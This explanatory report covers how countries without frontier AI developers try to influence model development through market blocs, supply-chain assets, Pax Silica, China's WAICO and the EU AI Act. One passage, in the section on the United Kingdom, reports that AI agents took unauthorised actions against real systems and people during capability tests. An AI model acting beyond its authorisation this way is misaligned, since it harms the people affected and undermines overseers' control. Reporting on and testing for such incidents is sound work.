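# How countries without frontier AI models can influence AI development: bloc negotiation, summits, safety research and shared evaluation tools

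## Countries with and without frontier AI models

A handful of companies, almost all in the United States or China, train the world's most capable AI models. People nearly everywhere use these models and feel their effects, which range from cheaper software to easier cyberattacks. A government with no such company on its territory cannot order one to train a model differently or withhold it, but it can try to influence the people who decide. Some governments bargain jointly over access to their markets, some host summits where companies make promises, and others fund safety research or tests that any developer can run.

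A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. A *non-frontier country* is one that hosts no frontier developer. The set of frontier models changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model capability, for roughly a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, found that no later model had led for much more than three months.

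With a closed model, the developer keeps the trained parameters (the "weights") on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Evaluation differs from verification, which checks whether a claim about a model is true, as an auditor does. An *AI safety or security institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is the best known outside the United States.

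### How far behind the others are

In late October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Google's best model had 50. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists another round of flagship models, all closed, that the same three companies released between 9 and 18 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published the model's weights in early November. Kimi is also the best open-weight model, so the 18-point gap between the leading American and Chinese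 models is currently also the gap between the leading closed and open models.

Points on an index are hard to interpret, so several groups convert them into time. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its comparison by country, which runs to the end of 2025, puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The lag in cyber capabilities looks somewhat longer than the general lag. In August, the UK institute put it at four to seven months for open models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

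The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the lag differently, in a comparison that Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises. He counts the days from the release of the first closed model to reach a given score to the release of an open model that matches it. By this measure, most open models lagged by two to six months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro by only 64 days. The lag then grows until a better open model is released. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open model, and 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached its score.

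The best Chinese models seem to be months behind the best American ones, and the available figures don't suggest that the gap shrank during 2026. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, despite claims that they were catching up. The size of the gap depends on the measure. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said in July that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had "all but erased" the American lead, and AI News reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the top American model led by just 2.7% in March. Axios relied on front-end coding tests by Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on anonymous answers. In Arena's general ranking for the third week of November, the best Chinese model came 22nd, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜*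 (2026). When Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of its index in October, the distance between the leader and the best open model went from 3 points to 12. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened controls on chips and American developers have made it harder to train other models on the outputs of their own.

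Countries other than the United States and China are further behind. Artificial Analysis judged Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI announced in October, the most capable model from outside those two countries. It scored 38 on the older version of the index, while at least five Chinese open-weight models scored between 39 and 46, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Those Chinese models trail the frontier by months, so Mistral's lag must be longer. South Korea produced eight "notable" models in 2025 by Epoch AI's count, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which cites the count, adds that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese systems.

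### What counts as a middle power

Much of the literature calls the larger countries without frontier AI models "middle powers". International relations scholars have never agreed on a definition. Some define the term by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or how a country's diplomats describe it. Writers on AI often narrow the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

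Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy rather than its wealth. It hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity lets it partly shape how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. They reject a definition by wealth because it would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on developers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several members of the G7. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, writes of "so-called middle powers" and also objects to measuring influence by economic size, since a country may hold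 one link of the supply chain that everybody needs. The usual example is the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML.

The definition by position suits the question of influence better because it identifies the disadvantage these countries share. They must govern products that foreign companies make, and they can neither license nor tax those companies. But the definition also groups states with very different resources, such as France and Kenya, which are at opposite ends of the composite score that Schwab and colleagues computed to check the spread of their sample.

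The definition also needs a threshold that separates frontier developers from the rest. Schwab and colleagues use the one in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law that treats a model as frontier if its training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025, took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and it puts Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at $5.8 \times 10^{24}$. Read literally, the threshold would exclude both models, Kimi K2.5 by a wide margin.

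### France, Canada and the United Kingdom

France is a non-frontier country on either measure. Mistral trains its own large models, but Schwab and colleagues place them below the California line on estimated computing power, and the index also places them below the frontier. Mistral still gives France a substitute for frontier models, though an inferior one. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes the company pitching the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Mistral's own independence is limited, however. Brookings notes its growing reliance on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft's money and business.

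Canada is in a similar position. Cohere, a Canadian company, trains and releases general-purpose models, and they too fall below the frontier threshold for estimated computing power. The Canadian government could regulate Cohere directly, but that would not affect frontier models.

The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent. Epoch AI listed it under both countries in a table that ends in December 2025, and under the United States alone in a table from 2026. Schwab and colleagues count the UK as a middle power, which fits their rule about where a developer has its headquarters only if the parent company counts as the developer. Their classification is probably right for questions of influence, because British law can apply to the laboratory's staff and offices, but the parent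 company makes the final decision on what Google sells.

Britain does have unusual knowledge of other countries' models. In July 2026 its institute published an account of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) acting without authorisation against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Few other governments could have produced this account, and the institute didn't need a domestic frontier developer to do it.

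### The life of a model

A model passes through six stages, and an outsider has a different opening at each.

1. Training. The developer chooses the data, trains the model and tunes its behaviour. This stage fixes the capabilities that every later product inherits. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children: whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and the safety tuning, wherever in the world the images later appear. Outsiders have no seat here. They can publish a safety method that the developer wants to use, or make some choice costly later on.
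2. Internal testing. The developer's staff run evaluations, often on unfinished versions. An outsider can supply the tests.
3. Outside testing. The developer lets a government institute or a private evaluator examine the model, ideally before release. The outsider may find a flaw that the staff missed, but it generally works by permission.
4. The release decision. The company decides whether to release, to whom and with what safeguards. In November Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.2 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme. An outsider can affect this decision through a legal condition of sale, an earlier public promise or an awkward test result.
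5. Distribution. The company sells use of the model or publishes the weights. Governments can restrict sales, and they can buy or negotiate terms. A developer can still correct or withdraw a closed model, whereas copies of an open-weight one stay where they are, and users can strip out the guardrails.
6. Incidents. Something goes wrong, and the developer investigates and perhaps repairs the model. Outsiders can require reports and pass on what they learn, which may affect how the developer trains the next model.

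Non-frontier countries have the most authority at the fifth stage, when the product enters their territory, and the least at the first, when the developer determines the properties that concern them. Schwab and colleagues find the same pattern in legislation, where binding duties fall mostly on those who deploy models. To change a model itself, a country has to use something it controls at a late stage to influence the people who make decisions at an early one.

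### Three kinds of access

The word "access" covers three different things in this debate.

*Market access* is the permission a developer seeks from a government to sell or offer its model in a country or bloc (a group of countries that negotiates, legislates or buys together).

*Supply access* is a country's assurance that its government, firms and citizens can keep using a frontier model. It depends on the developer and the developer's home government. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until the government lifted the controls. A shortage of computing power can also restrict access. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*).

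*Evaluator access* is an outside tester's permission to inspect and test a model, for instance before release or with its safeguards removed. Developers usually grant it to a particular institute for a particular purpose.

A country can have one form of access or influence without having another. Its institute may test a model months before release while its hospitals have no guarantee of being able to use it. A company may also sell a model freely in a country whose experts have examined it only as ordinary customers. A government can threaten to bar a model from its market, but carrying out the threat would cut off its own users.

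When a model's weights are openly available, a country that has downloaded them and owns enough computers to run the model can keep using it without anyone's permission. Its experts can test and modify the model as they like, though they still learn little about how the developer trained it. The country also loses much of the leverage it gets from controlling access to its market, because enforcing a ban on the model would require stopping people from copying a file. For now, these effects are limited to models some months behind the best.

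### Telling influence from activity

Governments' declarations, statutes, research papers and test reports influence AI development only if they lead a developer to do something it would not otherwise have done. The same test applies to every means of influence, but it is hard to know whether it has been met.

Timing sometimes shows whether a government caused a company to act. Anthropic's June suspension followed a US government order and ended when the order did, which leaves little doubt about the cause. Countries without frontier models seldom produce such clear evidence. If a developer changes its product in only one market, the local rule is the likely reason. If it makes the change worldwide, the influence is greater, but no unchanged market remains for comparison. Comparing companies that signed a commitment with those that did not can also help, but the firms readiest to sign may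 have already planned to comply.

A developer's own account helps when it is specific. A statement that testers found a particular flaw and the company repaired it before release is much stronger evidence than "We worked with the institute", especially if the testers confirm it. Even then, the company's staff might have found the flaw a week later without the testers.

Some influence leaves no record, as when a company drops a plan because it expects a regulator to object. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence that a measure failed, but the measure's supporters can't claim it as a success either.

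## What countries can bargain with, and why they gain or lose by pooling it

A developer will usually change a model for a foreign government only when refusing would hurt it more than complying. Countries without frontier developers own things that the developers, or the US and Chinese governments, would be worse off without. But these assets are spread across different countries, and US export rules limit what their owners can do with some of the most valuable ones.

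### The assets

Customers are probably the largest asset. Public authorities in the EU buy about 2 trillion euros of goods, works and services a year, equal to 13.6% of the EU's GDP, according to Brookings. Only a fraction of that could go to AI, but the total is 200 times the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres. The American government cares about foreign customers too. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Hudson Institute that American-led systems must become "the global default". A country can use its legal authority to turn its customers into leverage by setting conditions of sale, fining companies that break them and, as a last resort, keeping a model out of its market.

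Some countries can also bargain with their role in making chips. Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and that Taiwan's TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other machines that chip factories need, such as those that coat and etch wafers. South Korea has Samsung and SK Hynix. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a projection that South Korea would produce about 19% of the world's semiconductors in 2025 and more than 60% of its memory chips. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, so South Korea's share of memory chips matters more for AI than its overall share.

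Minerals give some poorer countries a part in the supply chain. Indonesia has nickel and copper. Kazakhstan has a quarter of the world's uranium reserves, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Central Asia's Growing Role In US Critical Minerals Strategy* (2026), and has begun to refine antimony, which is used in semiconductors. But a country that mines ore may still depend on Chinese plants to refine it, which weakens its position. China controls about 60% of the supply of rare earths and nearly all the refining, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

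Countries with cheap electricity and land can offer sites for data centres. Kazakhstan plans a "Data Center Valley" of up to one gigawatt, and Business Standard reports a deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion. The United Arab Emirates has gone further, using its capital, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and obtaining access to advanced models in return. The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, so for most other countries this bargaining asset is still only potential.

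Talent is harder to bargain with. The investor Anirudh Suri writes in Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* that the two superpowers have nearly 70% of the top AI researchers. The rest are spread across many countries, and no democratic government can withhold them, because they can take jobs abroad or sell their companies. Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, a sale Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss.

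### Who controls them

American rules can override a foreign company's control over its own products when they depend on American technology. Under the *foreign direct product rules*, the US Commerce Department can require a licence for goods that a foreign company makes abroad with American technology, including some chip-making equipment, Brookings notes. After Washington tightened its controls on China in 2022 and 2023, Samsung and SK Hynix needed American permission to keep equipping their Chinese factories. Seoul obtained temporary waivers, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them, as Tran reports.

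| Asset | Who decides how to use it | Can US rules override them? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer and business markets | Governments set the conditions; customers choose the product | No, though Washington can retaliate |
| Chip-making equipment | ASML and Tokyo Electron, within Dutch and Japanese export law | Yes, for products that rely on American technology |
| Chips and memory | TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, within their governments' export law | Yes, on the same ground |
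| Minerals | Governments and mining companies, and the refiners they sell to | No |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Governments, utilities and landowners | Not the site or the power, but the American chips inside |
| Talent | The researchers | No |
| Legal authority | Parliaments, regulators and courts | No, though Washington can retaliate |

The US Commerce Department tightened the restriction on data centres in November 2026, when it issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. A country that hosts a data centre with these chips therefore can't freely choose the centre's tenants. Even Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and factories, will remain exposed to American decisions because it will run on about 27,500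 Nvidia processors.

Countries that form a bloc also risk retaliation. Brookings expects that Washington could respond to an independent coalition by placing conditions on processor licences, tightening terms in cloud contracts or imposing tariffs on semiconductors. ECFR says that the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

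The assets that are hardest to replace are largely those that Washington can override. They are also poorly suited to changing a model. ASML sells to chip factories rather than to OpenAI, and an embargo on new machines would not affect a model already in service. Brookings advises against using these positions to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation the countries want to avoid. This leaves market access as the main thing a group of countries can bargain with on its own authority.

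### A bargaining example

The numbers in this example are invented and in arbitrary units of value. Suppose several countries want a developer to meet a safety duty, such as removing a dangerous capability from a model. Meeting it costs the developer $C = 300$, once. Selling in each country is worth $m = 50$ to the developer.

If one country threatens to keep the model out, the developer can lose 50 or spend 300, and it refuses. Five countries together put 250 at risk, which is still too little. With six, the developer stands to lose as much as the duty costs, and here it complies in the case of a tie. A bloc of $k$ countries succeeds when

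$$k \times m \ge C.$$

That condition assumes the countries would carry out the threat, which means doing without the model. Let $v$ be the value of the frontier model to a country and $o$ the value of its *outside option*, the best substitute it can get if there is no deal. Let $b$ be the benefit of the safety duty and $p$ the chance that the developer yields.

A country that gives in gets the model without the duty, worth $v$. A country that holds out gets $v + b$ if the developer yields and $o$ if it doesn't, or $p(v + b) + (1 - p)o$ on average. Holding out is better when

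$$p \times b > (1 - p) \times (v - o).$$

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. If $p = 0.5$, $b = 20$ and $v = 40$, the expected gain is 10. With a good substitute ($o = 25$), the expected loss is 7.5 and the country holds out. With a poor one ($o = 10$), the expected loss is 15 and it gives in. The country breaks even at $o = 20$.

The two conditions are connected because $p$ depends on how many other countries hold out. A government that expects only three or four others to hold out should put $p$ near zero, and it will then give in even if its substitute is fairly good. Six countries that all want the duty can therefore fail to get it because each doubts that the others will hold out.

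### Duties on the model and duties in each market

The duty in the example applies to the model itself, so the developer pays for it once, however many countries ask for it. Each new member of the bloc therefore adds 50 to the threat without raising the cost. Safety tuning and tests before release work roughly this way.

Now suppose the countries ask for something the developer must provide in each of them, such as a local office that costs 60. One country fails because it puts only 50 at risk. Ten countries together also fail because they put 500 at risk but ask for offices that cost 600. If each office cost 30, a single country could get one alone. The bloc makes no difference in either case.

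Several popular demands are local in this sense. Suri wants a bloc of middle powers to grant market access in return for local data centres, investment in local research and training for local engineers. These may be worth having, but pooling markets does little to obtain them beyond stopping companies from playing the members off against each other. His demand that companies share model weights is different, because a developer that hands over the weights gives up its secret only once. Doing so would cost the developer far more than most safety duties.

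A developer can also avoid changing its existing model by making a separate version that meets the bloc's requirement. If the separate version costs only 100, two countries are enough to get it, but customers elsewhere keep using the old one.

### What a wider capability gap does

The term $v - o$ is how much more the frontier model is worth to a country than what it would use instead. As this difference grows, the country's threat to hold out weakens, even if the substitute is as good as before. If $v$ rises from 40 to 60 while $o$ stays at 25, the expected loss from holding out rises from 7.5 to 17.5, and the country that used to hold out now gives in.

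The mathematician John Nash explained in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) why a poor outside option hurts even when nobody makes a threat. He derived from a few assumptions about rational bargaining that two parties would choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If they can also pay each other, each receives the value of its outside option plus half of what the deal adds. In the example, a deal is worth $v = 40$ to the country and $m = 50$ to the developer, whose outside option is zero. If the country's outside option is worth $o$, its share is $(v + m + o)/2$, which is 57.5 when $o = 25$ and 50 when $o = 10$. The country therefore gets 7.5 less from each deal when its substitute is worse by 15.

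The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' index only roughly measures $v - o$. A ministry that summarises letters may lose almost nothing by switching to an open-weight model, while a bank that defends itself against AI-assisted hackers may lose a lot. Suri proposes that the bloc threaten to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricts access. The best of those models are Chinese, which lowers their value to an American ally. The political scientist Takahiro Tsuchiya told Business Standard that Japan wouldn't reject Chinese models for "lower-risk applications", which implies that Japan has a tolerable substitute for ordinary work but a poor one where security is at stake.

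Customers pay more for a better model, so losing a market also costs the developer more, which partly offsets this. If $m$ rose from 50 to 75, four countries would be enough to outweigh the cost of the duty. But a developer that is short of computing power can sell the freed capacity elsewhere. If it recovers 30 of the original 50 that way, each country's refusal costs it only 20, and the bloc needs fifteen members. Some companies currently lack the computing power to meet demand for the best models, so the market a country threatens to close may be worth much less to them than their sales there.

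### Why members leave

In the example, a bloc of ten has four more members than it needs. If one leaves, the developer still stands to lose 450 and complies. The country that left gets the safer model along with everyone else, and it avoids the risk of losing access during the dispute. Even a small side offer, such as priority for computing capacity worth 5, is enough to draw a member away.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a large group pursues a benefit nobody can be excluded from, each member does better by leaving the effort to the others, because its own contribution makes no noticeable difference. Countries that never joined the bloc can also enjoy such a benefit without contributing.

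Four countries can leave the bloc of ten without ending the duty. When a fifth leaves, only 250 remains at risk and the duty fails. A developer that makes five secret offers worth 5 each therefore spends 25 to avoid a cost of 300. If the offers are open, the total rises to a little over 40, because after four departures the remaining six can see that the next exit will end the duty, and the fifth country will want more than the 20 it stands to lose. In a bloc of exactly six, no member will leave for 5, but the developer needs to win over only one, for just over 20. The developer's home government can make these offers too, and it has more to give, including chips, investment and military protection.

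Suri concedes that middle powers face incentives to seek individual deals and points to their conduct over American tariffs. The worked example also favours blocs by assuming that every member values the duty equally. According to ECFR, most middle powers currently have little interest in joint AI regulation, and Japan and India have both chosen light rules. For such a country, $b$ is close to zero, so it would lose more than it gained from any threat.

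### Laws and club goods as remedies

One remedy is to take the decision away from the people who might give in. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by visibly destroying its own freedom to concede. A law that automatically excludes any model without the required safeguards does this, because a minister can't waive it in return for a developer's offer of a new research centre. The EU AI Act comes closest to this, since individual member states can't exempt a favoured company.

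In the example, such a law works by raising $p$. The country with the poor substitute, $o = 10$, gives in at $p = 0.5$. If the law convinces the developer that exclusion will happen and $p$ rises to 0.7, the expected gain becomes 14 and the expected loss 9, so the country is better off standing firm. But if the developer refuses anyway, every member loses the model. Parliaments can also amend or postpone laws, and a developer that expects this has less reason to yield.

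A second remedy is a *club good*, a benefit that members share and outsiders can be denied. Olson called such rewards "selective incentives" because they go only to those who contribute. If each member of the bloc of ten would lose a benefit worth 15 by leaving, each of the developer's five secret offers must exceed 15, which raises the total from 25 to more than 75.

Most proposals centre on computing power. Suri suggests a "Common Compute Reserve" for the bloc's researchers and startups. ECFR would let other middle powers use the EU's gigafactories, which may hold up to 100,000 advanced chips, if they contributed money and opened their own facilities in return. Brookings proposes more generally that countries contributing finance, energy, data or purchasing commitments should get matching rights to the shared infrastructure, and keep them only while they continue to contribute. Shared tests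 of models could also serve as a club good, as could a jointly built frontier model, though the model would cost far more.

The European record is mixed. Airbus was a company with a balance sheet and binding orders from launch customers. Gaia-X, a project for European data and cloud infrastructure, had a standards association and little capital, and Brookings notes that years of work produced no rival to the American cloud companies. The threat of losing a club good can't keep members in the club until the good exists, and the EU doesn't expect its first gigafactories to operate until about mid-2028. Even a successful club might never make a demand of a developer. ECFR recommends that members begin with joint development and leave governance for later, which would make the group easier to form but postpone the question of influence.

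### Pax Silica

While these proposals went unimplemented, the United States and China each recruited countries into a grouping of its own. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed at the start, according to VOA. Asia Times reported that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, Taiwan came as a guest, and Washington left India out. The EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France. By September, Brookings counted 24 signatories, including the countries that hold most of the assets described above.

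Ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they define the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure behind AI, call their protection "a shared endeavor", stress cooperation in enforcing each country's own rules, and resolve to set up working groups. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that five groups were proposed, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", and that the participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

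The declaration places no duty on AI developers and guarantees no one access to a model. It comes closest to such a guarantee in its preamble, which refers to "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, did not sign.

Pax Silica does pool the assets of middle powers, but for a purpose Washington chose, which is to keep technology and infrastructure out of hostile hands. In terms of the example, it looks more like a collection of side offers than a bloc. Members can share in AI investment projects, and they gain some protection against Chinese pressure on supplies without giving up their right to regulate. But they could lose these benefits if they later join others in a demand that Washington dislikes.

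### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, none of them a major Western democracy. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as international cooperation and global governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

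WAICO's members hope for development aid as much as for a say in the rules. At the conference where WAICO began, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* mentions a study that compared WAICO with fifteen existing AI governance bodies. None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put development at the centre of its agenda, which left that focus open to Beijing.

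WAICO is a weak club in Olson's sense, because its most attractive benefit, open-weight Chinese models, is available to non-members. Chinese grants and loans for AI-related projects have also gone to at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, far more than the organisation has members. The United States, by contrast, controls things it can withhold, such as advanced chips and closed models. Chinese models could become less available, since China has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*.

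### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, when its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed in Washington. He signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London defence institute RUSI, calls Kazakhstan the only country in both groups. Sources disagree on whether Qatar is a founding member of WAICO. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) names it as one, but the list of all 29 founders in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Oman and not Qatar. Supercar Blondie is not an authority on diplomacy, but its list does have the expected ten African and twelve Asian countries.

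Washington objected quickly. On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June. The department wrote that Pax Silica was a commitment and could not coexist with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter, but the department has since told the press that countries can't be trusted partners while they substantively engage in initiatives with a competing vision.

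The draft never names China, and Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers that has nothing to do with Beijing. If Washington read the rule that way, every country in Pax Silica would have to weigh the loss of American goodwill before joining an independent bloc.

Kazakhstan has faced no visible penalty for its choice so far. By late August, it and Uzbekistan, another WAICO founder, were dismissing the warning, according to bne IntelliNews (2026). Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told The Times of Central Asia that his country was unlikely to abandon AI cooperation with China, a neighbour and leading trading partner, though much would depend on how far Washington would go. In October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio brought about 200 American business leaders to a meeting with the five Central Asian states, four of which had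 joined WAICO. Kazakhstan didn't sign the November declaration, but more than half of the Pax Silica countries didn't either, so its absence is little evidence of a penalty.

Kazakhstan has used its position to get investment from both the United States and China. It has the Nvidia deal, and local officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. It also wants to host WAICO's first meeting. *Kazakhstan* (Kassenova, 2026) calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures of power, so this is a considerable success. But these arrangements concern supply and investment, and neither obliges a developer in California or Beijing to train or test a model differently.

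### Swing states and the time left for hedging

Tran makes a general case for staying between the two powers. Tran's "technological swing states" have technical and political capacity but can't impose rules on others, and they benefit from two kinds of uncertainty. First, outsiders can't fully verify what a rival's AI systems do, so they come to rely on certificates and audits from institutions that both sides trust. Second, nobody knows which technologies and rules will prevail, so a state that delays its choice avoids a damaging mistake. Until it chooses, each power also has a reason to treat it well so that it doesn't join the other.

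The three countries Tran studies each use this uncertainty differently. South Korea delays. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, yet it depends on the United States for security, and the temporary waivers gave its companies time to adjust. Singapore works with different partners on different subjects and offers testing and certification frameworks that fit several countries' rules. India tries to change the subject of the debate, for example by using its 2023 G20 presidency to push development and inclusion up the agenda.

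The evidence that this yields power is weaker than the argument for it. Washington could withdraw South Korea's waivers from American rules, and Tran acknowledges that the position is fragile. Tran also doesn't claim to offer a full causal theory, and the paper covers only three countries, all unusually capable. India and Singapore may have influenced the language of international texts and the practice of their neighbours, but Tran doesn't trace any of this to a change in a frontier model. Since the paper appeared, all three countries have signed the San Francisco Declaration.

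Kyle Chan of Brookings gives a better reason to expect swing states to keep some leverage. He told Business Standard that Washington already has a network of allies while Beijing must court other countries to build a coalition, and that this competition lets swing states ask for more. Others in the same report think these countries may soon lose the freedom to choose. Washington now says openly that partners must pick a side. Chatham House adds that a country that buys from all sides may attract suspicion from each of them and needs a lot of expertise to keep the different systems working together. Brookings expects switching to become more expensive as factories and public services adopt foreign AI, because workers learn one company's tools and data accumulates in its systems.

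The last of these arguments seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on whether Washington carries out its warning. In the formula, a country whose hospitals and tax offices rely on one supplier has a lower $o$, whatever other models are on the market. Kazakhstan still benefited from hedging in 2026, but that doesn't show hedging will help once the data centres are running.

Hedging also conflicts with pooling. A swing state gets side offers by keeping both powers unsure of what it will do, but a bloc needs members it can predict. The more a country gains from keeping its intentions unclear, the less the other members can rely on it when the developer tests whether the bloc will carry out its threats.

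Singapore may be the next test. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and has said it is considering joining WAICO. If it joins, Washington will have to decide whether to enforce its rule against a partner much harder to replace than Kazakhstan.

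## Setting conditions for selling AI models in a shared market

The European Union has gone further than any other group of countries in setting safety requirements for selling AI models. Its AI Act, a 2024 law, covers any company that offers a model in the EU's single market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

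### What the AI Act requires

The Act defines a *general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The heaviest duties apply only to GPAI models "with systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

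The European threshold is a tenth of the Californian one, low enough to cover GPT-5 by Epoch AI's estimate. Kimi K2.5 still falls below it, so a strong Chinese open-weight model could avoid the heavier duties unless the Commission designated it.

Every GPAI developer must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also:

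- test the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't release the developer from these extra duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), though models that were on the market before August 2025 get a transition period. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks in question, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The developer can do the testing itself, and Schwab and colleagues point out that even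 the EU does not require a third party to do it.

### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. Independent experts provided more in a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk. It lists risks and asks for steps such as human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a user could already do. Its provisions on loss of control include an obligation not to proceed under certain conditions.

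The Code is weaker on near misses. A developer has to update its safety framework or its report on the model only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a near miss materially undermines its case for the model's safety. The developer therefore decides whether the AI Office learns of the near miss.

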